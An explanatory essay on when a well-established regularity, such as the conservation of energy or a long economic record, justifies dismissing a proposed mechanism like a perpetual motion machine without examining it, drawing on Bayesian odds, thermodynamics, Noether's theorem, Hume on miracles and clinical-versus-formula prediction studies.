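# When Empirical Regularities Justify Dismissing a Proposed Mechanism Without Examining It

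## The question and a way to put numbers on it

People often reject a proposed machine, theory or forecast before finding anything wrong with it, because it conflicts with a pattern that has held so far. The standard example is the perpetual motion machine. An inventor shows an engineer drawings of a device full of wheels, magnets and floats, and says it will drive a pump indefinitely without fuel. The engineer spends twenty minutes on the drawings and cannot find the mistake. Is she justified in refusing to look further?

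Most physicists would say yes. In *Why We Don't Discuss Perpetual Motion Machines (PMM)*, Anorlunda explains why the website Physics Forums bans the topic. He grants that perhaps nobody can find the flaw in a given design, but holds that the design will fail anyway. Patent offices also have special rules for perpetual motion applications. People reason the same way from weaker regularities, as when an economist dismisses a forecast of explosive growth because growth has always been slow, or when someone dismisses a warning about artificial intelligence because earlier warnings of catastrophe came to nothing.

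The pattern in each case is a regularity, meaning something that has held in all or nearly all observed instances, whether or not anyone knows why. The inventor proposes a mechanism, a specific causal account of how parts interact to produce an outcome. The engineer dismisses the mechanism without examination if, before looking for its flaw, she judges it too unlikely to be worth checking. A regularity's warrant is the degree to which it justifies her confidence that the mechanism fails, and this varies greatly from one regularity to another.

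The laws of thermodynamics provide the strongest grounds for dismissing a mechanism without examining it. The first law is the conservation of energy. The second holds that the entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) never decreases, which is why heat does not pass unaided from a cold body to a hot one. Anorlunda describes how an engineer uses these laws. She draws an imaginary black box around the machine and compares what crosses its walls. Energy in must equal energy out, plus losses, plus any change in the energy stored inside. She can check this without looking at the wheels and magnets. But the regularity applies only if a scope condition holds, which here is that she accounts for everything that crosses the walls or is stored inside. If she overlooks a battery in the box, the machine may seem to run for a while without using any energy.

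A stylized fact in economics is a broad statistical pattern stated without its exceptions. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Charles Jones writes that US growth has been surprisingly stable at 2% a year over the past 150 years, an average that includes booms and depressions. He attributes part of the growth since the 1950s to forces that cannot continue forever, such as rising educational attainment, and infers that growth could slow. Anyone who uses the 2% figure to rule out a forecast is therefore relying on a pattern whose explanation gives reasons to expect it to change.

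Technology trend lines are another kind of regularity. Examples are the number of transistors on a chip, the price of a solar panel, and the error of a language model. Machine-learning researchers use the term "scaling law" for a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. People cite trend lines against predictions of a sudden jump and against predictions of a stall. In both cases they assume that whatever produced past improvements will keep producing them at the same pace.

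### Disbelieving, declining to examine, and calling impossible

Rejecting a claim can mean several things. Disbelieving it means thinking it more likely false than true. Declining to examine it means judging that checking it is not worth the effort. Calling it impossible, in the strict sense, means giving it a probability of zero, which no evidence could then raise.

In ordinary life, how sure people are of something doesn't alone determine whether they check it. Someone who hears a smoke alarm may be fairly sure that it is only the toast, but will still go and look, because looking takes little effort and a fire could do serious damage. The same person believes a colleague's account of what he had for lunch without checking it.

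The policy of Physics Forums rests on both practical reasons and a claim about physics. Anorlunda reports that the site once tried a loosely moderated area for such ideas, but the discussion was poor, the area still took up a good deal of the moderators' time, and the inventors hardly ever changed their minds. These would be reasons not to examine the designs even if one in a million worked. The article also calls the machines "Impossible", with a capital letter, to mean that they cannot occur within the current formulation of physical law. That claim needs different support, and the words "current formulation" leave open the possibility that physical law could be revised.

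### A small decision model

To see when declining is reasonable, the engineer needs a probability and a price. Bayes' theorem gives the probability. Its most convenient form is the one in odds, which Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys derived in 1921, as Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

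The prior odds are the odds that the machine works before anyone has looked at the drawings, and the regularity informs them. The evidence here is that the design looks sound at a glance. The likelihood ratio is how often a sound design would look that way divided by how often an unsound one would.

In an invented example, the prior odds that a design is sound are 1 to 10,000, and an engineer who glances at each design passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 9, so the posterior odds are 9 to 10,000. In a pile of 100,010 drawings, ten of them sound, the engineer would pass nine of the sound ones and 10,000 of the unsound ones. A design that passes has a 9 in 10,009 chance of being sound, or about 0.09%. The engineer should therefore still disbelieve it, even though the glance was good evidence.

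Whether she should look further depends on what a success would be worth:

examine when (probability of success) × (value of success) > cost of checking

Suppose a proper check costs $5,000 of her time. At 0.09% it pays only if a working machine would be worth more than about $5.6 million. For a slightly better garden pump she should hand the drawings back; for a new source of power she should keep them. Her degree of disbelief is identical in the two cases. (The value here is what the check itself would gain. If the inventor is going to build the thing next week regardless, she can wait and see, and checking gains her much less.)

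The model also shows why failing to find a flaw can be such weak evidence that a design works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, describes an acquaintance who believed that his system of wheels and gears would produce thrust without pushing against anything, and who had a spreadsheet meant to prove it. Classical mechanics conserves momentum, so a spreadsheet that applies its rules correctly cannot show such thrust. But extra gears can make the calculation long enough to hide a mistake. In the model, complication raises the share of unsound designs that pass a quick inspection. If 60% of them pass instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 1.5, and a design that passes has about 1 chance in 6,700 of being sound. An inventor who discards every design in which he can see a fault has much the same effect, because the unsound designs that reach the engineer are the ones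 with well-hidden faults.

Enough independent evidence can still overcome low prior odds. If the design passed five independent checks, each as discriminating as the engineer's original glance, the odds would rise to nearly 6 to 1 in its favour. But independence is hard to get, because five colleagues with the same training may all miss the same mistake.

But if she had started from odds of one to a million billion, even a payoff of all the money in the world would not justify spending the $5,000. So the decision depends almost entirely on how far a regularity can lower the prior odds.

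### What counting alone can give

One way to set the prior odds is to count past cases. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) gives the classic method, now called the rule of succession. If an event has happened on all n occasions so far, and one starts out regarding every underlying frequency as equally likely, the probability that it fails next time is 1/(n+2). Laplace took five thousand years of history, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds on tomorrow's sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. That figure assumes no knowledge beyond the count, and he added at once that the odds are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

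Statisticians have a companion rule for the worst case, called the "rule of three". After n trials without an exception, an upper 95% confidence bound on the exception rate is about 3/n. If the exception rate is p, the chance of seeing no exceptions in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged the rule on surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations, and gave it for n above 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3%.

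Both rules assume that the cases are independent and alike. The record of American growth has 150 annual figures. If none of them shows an explosion of growth, the rule of succession puts the chance of one next year at 1 in 152, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2%. The record for engines is far larger, even counting only one year's output. According to OICA's *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, manufacturers worldwide built 96.4 million motor vehicles in 2025. Nobody meters each one, but people would notice a car that ran without fuel or charge. If we count all 96.4 million as cases without an exception, the chance that the next vehicle runs without fuel or charge is about 1 in 96 million, with an upper bound near 1 in 32 million.

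Suppose the engineer treats a new mechanism as the next case in the record, then applies the glance and the $5,000 check from before.

| Source of the prior odds | Prior odds that the mechanism works | Probability after passing the glance | Value above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 annual growth figures | 1 to 151 | 5.6% | about $89,000 |
| The invented example | 1 to 10,000 | 0.09% | about $5.6 million |
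| 96.4 million vehicles | 1 to 96.4 million | about 1 in 10.7 million | about $54 billion |

Taken as a bare count, the growth record justifies disbelieving a proposed mechanism but rarely justifies refusing to examine it. The last row gives an odder result. A machine that supplied power forever without fuel would surely be worth more than $54 billion, so an engineer who relied only on the count of vehicles would have to examine every perpetual motion machine that passed her first glance. Physicists dismiss such machines without examining them. If they are right to do so, their confidence must come from something other than that count.

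The assumptions also fit the engines better than the economic record. Each year's economy has mostly the same factories, workers and methods as the year before, so 150 annual figures are weaker evidence than 150 independent cases. If we count decades instead, there are fifteen cases and the 95% bound is about 18%. The assumption that the new case is like the earlier ones is a problem for both records, because the proponent of a new mechanism usually says that it differs from them in exactly the respect that matters.

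Philosophers and statisticians noticed long ago that counting conforming cases gives little support to a general rule. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) shows that, under Laplace's assumptions, n conforming cases give only even odds that the next n+1 will all conform, and zero probability that the pattern will hold forever without exception. The philosopher C. D. Broad reached a similar result for finite populations in 1918, finding that a general rule does not become probable until someone has sampled nearly the whole class. Jeffreys called this preposterous, since it would mean that nobody could be reasonably sure that apple trees will always bear apples.

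He and Wrinch repaired it by reserving some prior probability for the law itself, the hypothesis that there are no exceptions. In 1932 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a version that left this prior probability open. If it is set at one half, as Wagenmakers and colleagues do by default, the chance that the next case breaks the pattern falls from 1/(n+2) to 1/(n+2)², which for 150 cases means 1 in 23,104 instead of 1 in 152. This large reduction depends on the one half, which is an assumption and does not come from the record. A clean record of n cases multiplies the odds on the law by n+1, whatever they were to begin with. If the law starts with a probability of one in a thousand, 150 clean cases raise it only to about 13%.

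*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example with the same structure. A new contrast agent for X-rays has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But radiologists know that the old agent harms about 0.15% of patients. Suppose they expect a similar risk from the new one, and are 95% sure that it is less than five times as great. Then the same 167 patients give a 95% bound of 0.11%, about sixteen times lower. The difference comes from what the radiologists already knew about agents of this kind, so the lower bound is reliable only to the extent that the new agent resembles the old one.

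### The chance that the argument is wrong

Knowledge of causes and laws can push a probability far below anything a count could reach. It also brings a risk of its own, because the person who applies the law may have got something wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. They wrote about the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, but the formula fits any argument that something will not happen:

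P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

In the engineer's case, X is the claim that the machine works, and A is the claim that her argument against it is sound and applies to this machine. P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Her black-box calculation gives only P(X|A). Ord and colleagues point out that an expert who calls something impossible has shown at most that P(X|A) is zero, and that P(X) can still be above zero.

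Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Refining the report's figure further would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in this example would lower the total by about a tenth of one per cent.

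One in a thousand is a fair guess for the rate of serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety analysis for an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the reasoning had a gap. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe the alternative, though their corrected estimate of the risk was still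 tiny.

An argument can fail in its theory, in its model of the particular case, or in its arithmetic. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The model is also the more likely source of error in the case of the inventor's machine. Conservation of energy is about as certain as anything people know. It is much less certain that the engineer has accounted for all the energy entering the machine. A device powered by daily changes in air pressure, for example, would run without fuel and still conserve energy.

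The invented prior odds could have come from this calculation. Suppose P(X|A) is zero, so that the law excludes the machine completely if it applies. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the engineer has misapplied the law, and a 1% chance the design works if she has. The design's chance of working is then 1 in 10,000, the figure the example began with. Her prior odds come entirely from doubt about her own argument, and none of that doubt concerns the wheels and magnets, so it would make sense to spend her first hour on the walls of the box, looking for an energy source she had left out. A second argument, independent and equally reliable, would cut the chance that both fail to 1 in 10,000. The design would then start at one in a million, and only a prize of more than half a billion dollars would justify a $5,000 check after a successful glance.

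Doubt of this kind leaves some small probabilities unchanged. A lottery ticket may have one chance in ten million, and the organisers may have made a mistake, but a mistake is as likely to favour any other ticket, so P(X|not A) is also about one in ten million and the total stays the same. The correction also matters little when the original estimate is moderate; Ord and colleagues give the example of 10% becoming 10.001%. It matters most when X is extremely unlikely if the argument holds but much more likely if it fails. P(X|not A) is the hardest number to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that for the accelerators nobody has much idea what it should be. The engineer is better placed to estimate it, because she knows that most new machines fail for ordinary reasons even when no law of physics rules them out.

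## The view that a law of physics can settle the matter unseen

Physicists who refuse to examine perpetual motion machines have a precedent older than thermodynamics. On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop examining papers that claimed to square the circle, that is, to construct a square of exactly the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie* (Jacob, 2005) recounts that the decision in the minutes mentions only circle squaring, though the members complained that papers on similar subjects also wasted their time. The mathematician Ernest William Hobson gives the resolution's full scope, which also included doubling the cube, trisecting an angle and perpetual motion machines.

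La Frainaye, a valet of the duc d'Orléans, wrote the paper that provoked the vote. He put π at 256/81, or about 3.1605, using his own rule that the square root of a number is one eighth of it, which is true of no positive number except 64. An academician could have rejected the result without reading the rule, because Archimedes had proved that π is less than 3 1/7, or about 3.1429, so every derivation of 3.1605 contains a mistake.

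The Academy had no such theorem against circle squarers in general. Its published reasons, which Jacob sets out, mostly concern the futility of replying to them. More than seventy years of experience had persuaded the members that criticism never changed an author's mind. They hoped that a public refusal would end a popular rumour that governments had promised large rewards for a solution. They also believed that the obsession had ruined several families, but Jacob discounts this reason because barely ten of the about 150 authors she identified behaved unreasonably. The one mathematical reason was that James Gregory and Newton had each given a proof that a related problem was impossible, which made it likely that squaring the whole circle was too. The Academy's reason for refusing perpetual motion was physical. Even without friction, it argued, a motive force can produce only an effect equal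 to its cause.

Jean d'Alembert, who was behind the decision, had learned from experience how much effort replying took. Between 1742 and 1745 he wrote six negative reports on ten papers by a cleric named Ancelot, who made the same error each time in a slightly different form. Other members thought they could educate the circle squarers. One of them, the astronomer Edme Jeaurat, handled nearly all the papers for more than ten years, but in 1775 he took on other duties and had much less time for this work.

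The members were right about the circle, although the full proof came only in 1882, when Ferdinand Lindemann showed that π is not a solution of any algebraic equation with whole-number coefficients. They had long been confident. According to a remark in the Academy's volume for 1701, geometers would have declared the problem impossible long ago if they had dared to speak without absolute proof.

It is less clear whether the academicians of 1775 had equally good grounds for dismissing perpetual motion. *The law of entropy increase and the Meissner effect* (2022), a paper that disputes the second law itself, objects that they could not have known any thermodynamics. That is true, but they did know mechanics. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, describes how Simon Stevin correctly worked out the forces on an inclined plane in the late sixteenth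 century by assuming that gravity alone cannot drive perpetual motion. In the 1720s John Desaguliers, a colleague of Newton's, gave a general argument against a wheel whose inventor kept its workings covered. A device that runs on gravity alone must keep lowering its centre of mass. After a full turn the weights are back at their original height, so they have lost any speed they gained on the way down.

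Desaguliers's argument did not depend on how the weights were arranged, but it applies only to machines that run on gravity. Johann Bernoulli thought that the wheel might combine gravity with some other "active principle", such as fermentation, and nobody in 1775 had a law that covered heat, chemistry and magnetism together. When the Academy refused all perpetual motion machines that year, it was extrapolating from mechanics. Physicists did not establish the general conservation of energy until the middle of the nineteenth century.

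By 1911 the United States Patent Office could cite that law. American Heritage's *Why Won't They Work* reports that the Office had granted about ten perpetual motion patents before a fire in 1836. The Office later began to demand a working model, but only after the inventor had paid his fees. Scientific American's *The Inventor's Department* (1911) printed a new ruling in which the Commissioner of Patents called such devices physical impossibilities and said an applicant could rebut this only by exhibiting a working model. An examiner would make "no examination as to the merits". The Office would hold the application as incomplete and treat it as abandoned if no model arrived within a year. The Commissioner presented this as a kindness, because an applicant who gave up at that stage could get his money back.

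The rule today is similar, though applications now go to an examiner. According to the Office's *Manual of Patent Examining Procedure*, applicants do not ordinarily have to supply a model to show that a device works, unless the case involves perpetual motion. An examiner who concludes that a machine cannot work rejects it for lacking the usefulness that patent law requires.

### Energy and entropy at the walls of the box

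The engineer who treats the machine as a black box, comparing only the energy that enters and leaves it, can conclude more if the machine runs in a cycle. After each cycle, every wheel, spring and fluid inside is back in its starting state, so the stored energy is unchanged and the net work that comes out equals the net heat that went in. If no heat or fuel went in, no net work comes out.

Many inventors accept that energy is conserved and propose machines that run on heat from their surroundings. A ship might draw heat from the sea to drive its propeller, leaving slightly colder water behind. Such a machine would conserve energy, and the idea has fooled competent people. Invention and Technology's *The Perpetual Search For Perpetual Motion* reports that B. F. Isherwood, a chief engineer of the US Navy, believed in the Zeromotor, an engine of this kind that John Gamgee designed in the 1880s.

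To exclude the ship, the engineer must also account for entropy. A large body at absolute temperature T that gives up heat Q loses entropy Q/T. The machine's entropy is unchanged after a full cycle, and work carries no entropy out. The total entropy would therefore fall by Q/T, which the second law rules out. So a machine that exchanges heat with only a single body at one temperature cannot turn heat into work over a full cycle, though it can turn work into heat.

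With a second, colder body the account can balance. The engine takes heat Q₁ from the hot body at T₁ and releases heat Q₂ to the cold one at T₂. The entropy gained by the cold body, Q₂/T₂, must be at least as large as the entropy lost by the hot one, Q₁/T₁. The work is the difference between the two amounts of heat, which gives the limit that Sadi Carnot discovered in 1824:

work ≤ Q₁ × (1 − T₂/T₁)

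An engine that takes 1,000 joules from a body at 600 K and releases heat at 300 K can deliver at most 500 joules of work, whether it uses steam, air or a semiconductor.

Energy and entropy depend only on a system's state, not on how it got there. When the machine returns to its starting state, the net change in each is zero however its parts are arranged, so the contents of the box don't affect either account. The engineer can therefore rule out designs that nobody has drawn yet, but she has to establish that the machine really does return to its starting state, with no battery running down and no metal slowly corroding.

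### A law that holds only on average

The second law is statistical. Heat is the random motion of molecules, and occasionally the molecules around a small device push it the right way. Museo Galileo's *The end of perpetual motion?* concludes that perpetual motion is possible in theory but extremely improbable. This might seem to leave room for an inventor's device, so it matters how improbable perpetual motion is.

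The answer comes from an equation that the physicist Christopher Jarzynski published in 1997. Take a device in contact with surroundings at temperature T, run it many times, and let W be the work extracted in each run. Then

average of exp(W/kT) = exp(−ΔF/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and ΔF is the change in the device's free energy, roughly the work that it could still deliver at that temperature. In a cycle ΔF is zero, so the average of exp(W/kT) is exactly 1. Now suppose that a fraction p of the runs yield at least some amount w. Those runs alone contribute at least p × exp(w/kT) to the average. The other runs cannot cancel any of this, because an exponential is never negative. So p × exp(w/kT) cannot exceed 1, and

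probability of extracting w or more ≤ exp(−w/kT)

In *Finite-time bounds on the probabilistic violation of the second law of thermodynamics*, Miller and Perarnau-Llobet (2022) give a more general form of the bound, which also covers processes that do not return to their starting point.

At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One microjoule, roughly the work of lifting a one-milligram grain of sand by ten centimetres, is 2.4 × 10¹⁴ times kT. The chance of extracting it in a cycle is therefore at most exp(−2.4 × 10¹⁴), or about 10 to the power of minus 105 trillion. Even if the machine had run a trillion cycles a second since the Big Bang, the chance of at least one success would still be at most about 10 to the power of minus 105 trillion. Museo Galileo compares perpetual motion with a monkey that types *War and Peace* at random. Extracting one microjoule in a cycle is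 less likely than the monkey typing twenty million perfect copies in a row.

Collecting the microjoule a little at a time over many cycles would not help either, because the bound also applies to the total work over those cycles.

For very small amounts of work the bound is weak. The chance of gaining kT or more can be as high as 37%, and physicists have built devices that exploit this. *Probabilistic work extraction on a classical oscillator beyond the second law* (2024) cites an experiment with a single-electron transistor in which up to 65% of runs extracted more work than the second law allows on average. In *Optimal processes for probabilistic work extraction beyond the second law*, Cavina, Mari and Giovannetti (2016) worked out how to make such runs as frequent as possible and found that the limit depends on how large a loss the operator will accept when a run fails. In an invented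 case that just satisfies Jarzynski's equation, a device gains 0.4 kT in 64% of its cycles and loses 2 kT in the other 36%. Despite gaining work in most cycles, it loses nearly half a kT per cycle on average, so it could not keep a pump running.

Jarzynski's equation also applies only if the device starts in thermal equilibrium with its surroundings and the operator does not watch the molecules and adjust the device in response. An operator who does so can extract more work, but the engineer must then count the measuring equipment as part of the system and include the energy needed to run it and reset its memory.

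The figure of 10 to the power of minus 105 trillion is only P(X|A) in the formula of Ord and colleagues, the probability that the inventor's machine works if the engineer's argument is sound. It is not the overall probability that the machine works, because the engineer still has some doubt about her argument.

### Constraint and coincidence

Part of that doubt is about whether the law applies to a proposed machine at all. Physicists confirmed the conservation of energy by studying the forces they knew, and an inventor may say that his machine uses a force they have never studied.

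In *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations* (2011), the philosopher Marc Lange distinguishes two ways in which the law of conservation of energy could be true. It could be a coincidence, if gravity conserves energy because of the form of the law of gravity and electric forces do so because of the form of theirs, with no common reason. The law would then hold for every force examined so far, but a new force could break it. Or the law could be a constraint that explains why each of these forces has the features it has. Had there been another force, it would have had to conserve energy too.

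Elsewhere Lange gives an everyday example of a fact that constrains in this second way. A mother has 23 strawberries and wants to share them equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three. We can explain this without knowing how she handed them out, and any method she has not tried will fail too. If a different accident had caused each earlier failure, such as a dropped strawberry or a greedy child, those failures would give little reason to expect a new method to fail.

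The same observations can fit energy conservation being a constraint or a coincidence, but the two possibilities differ over what would happen with a force outside the sample. If conservation is a coincidence, the engineer's record covers only machines that use familiar forces, and an inventor's machine that uses an unfamiliar force falls outside it. She can dismiss a mechanism that nobody has studied only if conservation is a constraint.

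Physicists have sometimes been able to test which kind of regularity they had. In the 1920s they found that the electrons emitted in beta decay, a type of radioactivity, carried varying amounts of energy, as though some of it had vanished. Niels Bohr was ready to give up the conservation of energy in individual decays. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle was carrying off the missing energy, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Beta decay turned out to involve a force unknown when physicists formulated the law of conservation of energy, and the law held for that force too.

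Mirror symmetry, by contrast, turned out to be a coincidence in Lange's sense, though many good physicists had taken it for a constraint. The forces they understood well worked the same way in a process and in its mirror image, and most physicists expected the force behind beta decay to do so too. In 1957 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues reported that it did not.

The best theoretical reason to think that energy conservation is a constraint comes from a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918. It connects conserved quantities with symmetries. If the laws governing a system are the same at all times, its energy is constant, and if they are the same in all places, its momentum is. For a single particle the proof for energy is short. Physicists can derive the particle's motion from a function L of its position q, its speed v and possibly the time t. They define the energy as E = v × ∂L/∂v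 − L, and the equations of motion then give

dE/dt = −∂L/∂t

If the Lagrangian L does not depend explicitly on time, the energy E never changes. This holds whatever else L contains, so it covers forces nobody has thought of yet.

If the symmetry failed and gravity were 1% weaker at night, someone could raise a kilogram of water ten metres every night, let it fall every day, and gain about one joule each time.

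The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that a function of this kind, a Lagrangian, describes the system. The known fundamental forces satisfy this, but a new one might not. The second is that the laws do not change with time, which is itself an empirical regularity. Astronomers can check it, since light from distant galaxies shows that atoms behaved in very nearly the same way billions of years ago. The symmetry fails for the universe as a whole because space is expanding. Light loses energy as it travels, and general relativity has no generally accepted total that makes up for the loss. This makes no practical difference to a machine in a workshop.

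Noether's theorem also leaves part of Lange's question open. The derivation works in both directions, so the mathematics alone does not show that the symmetry is the reason for the conservation law. Lange thinks it would be, if the symmetry is a law about what the other laws can be like. The theorem still helps the engineer, because she can rely on a single assumption that people have tested in many independent ways instead of a list of forces that each conserve energy. The inventor then has to say how his machine gets around that assumption.

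The second law needs separate support, because Noether's theorem does not cover it. *Experimental quantum thermodynamics with linear optics* (2019) contrasts fundamental laws such as Newton's or Maxwell's equations with the second law, which limits every physical process. One can derive Jarzynski's equation without specifying the forces inside a device, provided that its parts obey the general form of mechanics and that it starts in equilibrium. To that extent, the second law also applies to mechanisms that nobody has studied.

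### Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

An engineer who relies on these laws will sometimes reject an argument even when she can't find a mistake in it. The spreadsheet from Yudkowsky's acquaintance shows why this can be reasonable. In Newtonian mechanics, two gears that touch exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so these forces add nothing to the total momentum. This is true however many gears there are, so adding a gear can hide the spreadsheet's error but cannot remove it. Yudkowsky argues that, similarly, nobody can form an accurate picture of something without evidence about it, however long their chain of reasoning.

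The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a general version of the engineer's attitude in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). For Fantl, being open-minded towards an argument involves being willing to lose confidence in one's own view if each step seems convincing and one cannot find a flaw. He argues that people often should not be open-minded in this sense, because they can know that a conclusion is false even when they cannot fault the argument for it. Zeno, for example, argued that a fast runner can never overtake a slow one, because the fast runner must first reach the point that the slow one has just left. Most people cannot say exactly what is wrong with this argument, but they know that fast runners overtake slow ones, so they know that it fails somewhere.

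In the early 1970s, Saul Kripke described a difficulty for this kind of reasoning, now known as the dogmatism paradox. If the engineer knows that the machine does not work, then she knows in advance that any evidence that it works is misleading. Since she does not want to be deceived, she should resolve now to ignore all such evidence in the future. Each step looks acceptable, but the conclusion would let anyone who knows something ignore all future evidence against it.

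Gilbert Harman gave what became the standard reply in his book *Thought* (1973). Knowing something now does not entitle a person to ignore evidence found later, because new evidence can destroy knowledge. The engineer may know today that any evidence for the machine would be misleading. But if she learns tomorrow that the machine has pumped water for a year in a sealed room while her most sceptical colleagues watched, she may no longer know that it does not work. If so, she also loses her reason for calling the evidence misleading.

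Fantl can accept this reply, because he claims only that knowledge often survives a clever argument, not that it survives every possible discovery. For the engineer, a sealed machine that runs for a year is much stronger evidence than a drawing in which she can find no flaw, since few unsound designs could run that long without a concealed source of energy. The Commissioner made the same distinction in his 1911 ruling, when he refused to have the drawings examined but was willing to accept a working model.

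A harder objection is that people who are wrong can reason in the same way. A physicist in 1956 who felt sure of mirror symmetry could have dismissed any argument against it by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Fantl's defence would not cover him, because it applies to people who know, but he would have felt just as sure as they do. So the strength of the engineer's conviction cannot justify her dismissing the machine. She needs reasons to think that her regularity is a constraint and that the machine falls within its scope, and she can give them for the conservation of energy.

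## The view that a long record of outcomes is enough

Most regularities are not supported by anything like Noether's theorem. Nobody has derived the 2% growth rate of the American economy from a symmetry, and a doctor who tells a patient that his backache will pass may know only that most backaches do. Many philosophers and psychologists think a long record can be enough without such support. In their view, someone who knows how similar cases turned out should usually trust that record over a persuasive account of why the next case will be different.

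### Miracles, frost and lottery numbers

David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people believe witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts. But they have also found that the dead do not come back to life. When a witness reports a resurrection, the two kinds of experience conflict, and a wise person goes with the stronger. So testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. Hume thought a listener could reject such a report without discovering how the witness had gone wrong. He praised Cardinal de Retz for rejecting a story that a man had regained a lost leg through a miraculous cure, without tracing how the story arose.

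Ice was the obvious difficulty, because people in hot countries had a perfect record of liquid water, yet travellers told them that it became solid in the north. In 1750 Hume added a passage about an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume wrote that the prince "reasoned justly", although he was wrong. In a later footnote Hume explained that the people of Sumatra had always seen water flow in their own climate but had never seen it in Muscovy in winter, so they could not be sure what it would do there. The prince's record therefore covered only a warm climate, and the reports came from a cold one.

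John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), objects that this explanation comes too late to help the prince. No two cases are alike in every respect, and the prince could not tell from his record that temperature was the difference that mattered. Earman thinks the prince could have found a hint elsewhere, since he must have seen steam condense and molten metal harden as they cooled. That would have given him a reason to assign the travellers' reports a small probability.

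Richard Price, the minister who arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability, attacked Hume's way of weighing evidence. Suppose a newspaper is right two times out of three and reports nine unusual events, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each event is rarer than an error in the newspaper, so a reader who followed Hume's rule would reject all nine reports, although about six are true. Readers also believe a newspaper that prints the winning number in a lottery, however unlikely that number was to win.

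Price concluded that if a witness has no motive to deceive, any report he makes is as likely to be true as his reports are in general. *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (Millican, 2013) uses a medical test to show that this goes too far. A disease affects one person in a million, and the test for it is wrong one time in a thousand. Nearly all positive results are therefore mistakes, as with the designs that pass the engineer's glance, and someone who tests positive has only about one chance in a thousand of having the disease. Hume's advice to ask whether the error or the event is less likely gives the right answer here.

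The lottery is different because a newspaper that makes a mistake could print any of the losing numbers. Suppose there are a million tickets and the newspaper misprints the result one time in a thousand. The chance that it prints 79 by mistake is about one in a billion, while the chance that 79 wins and the newspaper reports it correctly is about one in a million, so the reader should be 99.9% confident in the report. An inventor's claim is more like the medical test, because designs can fail in many ways but the inventors of the failures all report that the machine works.

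Earman's main criticism is of Hume's claim, as Earman reads him, that uniform experience makes a law certain. If a law's probability were exactly one, no later evidence could lower it, and looking for exceptions would be pointless. Yet physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons without seeing one decay, and they still spend money on experiments to look for decays. If the probability is slightly less than one, enough good testimony could in principle establish any exception, including a resurrection. Millican replies that Hume accepted this. In a letter of 1761, Hume wrote that a weaker proof gives way to a stronger one. On that reading, Hume is arguing that the listener should start with low prior odds and keep them in mind, which is much easier to defend than a claim of certainty.

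### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have since collected a great deal of data that Hume lacked on whether people who rely on records do better than people who use their judgement. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting such things as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would fail. Either a clinician studied the case and formed an opinion, or a clerk put a few facts into a formula based on earlier cases. The formula could be as crude as the one the sociologist Ernest Burgess used in the 1920s, which counted how many of 21 favourable facts applied to each prisoner seeking parole. Meehl found about twenty comparisons, and the clinicians were clearly better in at most one.

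Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the results in a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal, which still favours the formulas because they are cheaper.

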